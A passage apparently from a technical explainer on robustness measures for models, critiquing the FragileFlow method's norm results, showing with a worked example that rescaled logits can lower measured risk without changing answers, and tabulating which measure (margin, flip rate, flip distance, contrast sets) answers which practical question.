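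A separate comparison shows that a lower norm doesn't ensure better answers. The penalty on the grid alone lowered the norm by 13% on average and raised accuracy for the worst-answered option by 0.5 points. Adding the second penalty lowered the norm by only one more percentage point but raised the accuracy gain to 1.5 points. On a test of image textures, adding the method to both stages of training lowered the norm from 39.0 to 36.2, while accuracy under attack went from 22.7% to 22.3%, well within the variation between runs.

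#### Ruling out a change of scale

The norm could fall simply because training made all the logits larger. Li and colleagues use the same threshold for the models with and without FragileFlow, so larger logits would raise some margins above it without changing any answer.

Take four questions with the logits of the running example, 6.0, 5.2, 2.0 and 1.0, and suppose A is correct on three of them and B on the fourth. Set the threshold at 1 nat and, for simplicity, count the wrong-option probability in full below it and not at all above it:

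| | Counted when A is correct | Counted when B is correct | Average over the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 32.2% | 69.5% | 41.5% |
| Logits doubled | 0% | 83.2% | 20.8% |

Doubling the logits halves the measured risk but doesn't change any of the four answers. The three correct answers drop out of the count because their margin is now 1.6 nats, above the threshold.

Li and colleagues report no control for this. One control would be to divide the trained model's logits by a constant that makes its typical margin match the comparison model's, and then recalculate the norm. Dividing each model's margins by the shift that the perturbations cause in that model, as Shewale and colleagues did for compression, would be better still. Flip rates would also help, because a constant factor can't change them. It can't change accuracy either, so rescaling cannot explain the accuracy gain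 for the worst-answered option.

#### Learning to ignore too much

Training for stability can also make the flip distance too large, so that a model keeps its answer after the right answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained to withstand larger perturbations agreed less often with people on images altered to show a different digit. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

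FragileFlow's tests on language models used only alterations meant to preserve the right answer, so they can't show whether the trained models still change their answers when they should. Running contrast sets before and after training would test this. A drop in contrast consistency would mean that the model had become steadier partly by ignoring relevant changes.

### Which measure to use

Each measure is useful for some practical decisions and irrelevant to others.

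| Question | Measure that answers it | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers should we recheck after a small change, such as a switch of number format? | Logit margin | Start with the smallest margins. Errors with wide margins will go unnoticed. |
| How many answers will a planned change flip? | Flip rate | Measure it on a sample of similar questions under that exact change. |
| Which of two models should we deploy? | Flip rate, together with accuracy | Use perturbations in the proportions expected in use, and include edits that change the right answer. |
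| Can an attacker change this answer? | Flip distance | A successful attack proves that it is possible. Only a certificate rules it out, and only for the stated kind and size of change. |
| Will the model change its answer when the facts in the question change? | None of them alone | Use a contrast set, or compare the flip distance with the point where the right answer changes. |
| Is this answer true? | None of them | Check it against an answer key or other evidence from outside the model. |
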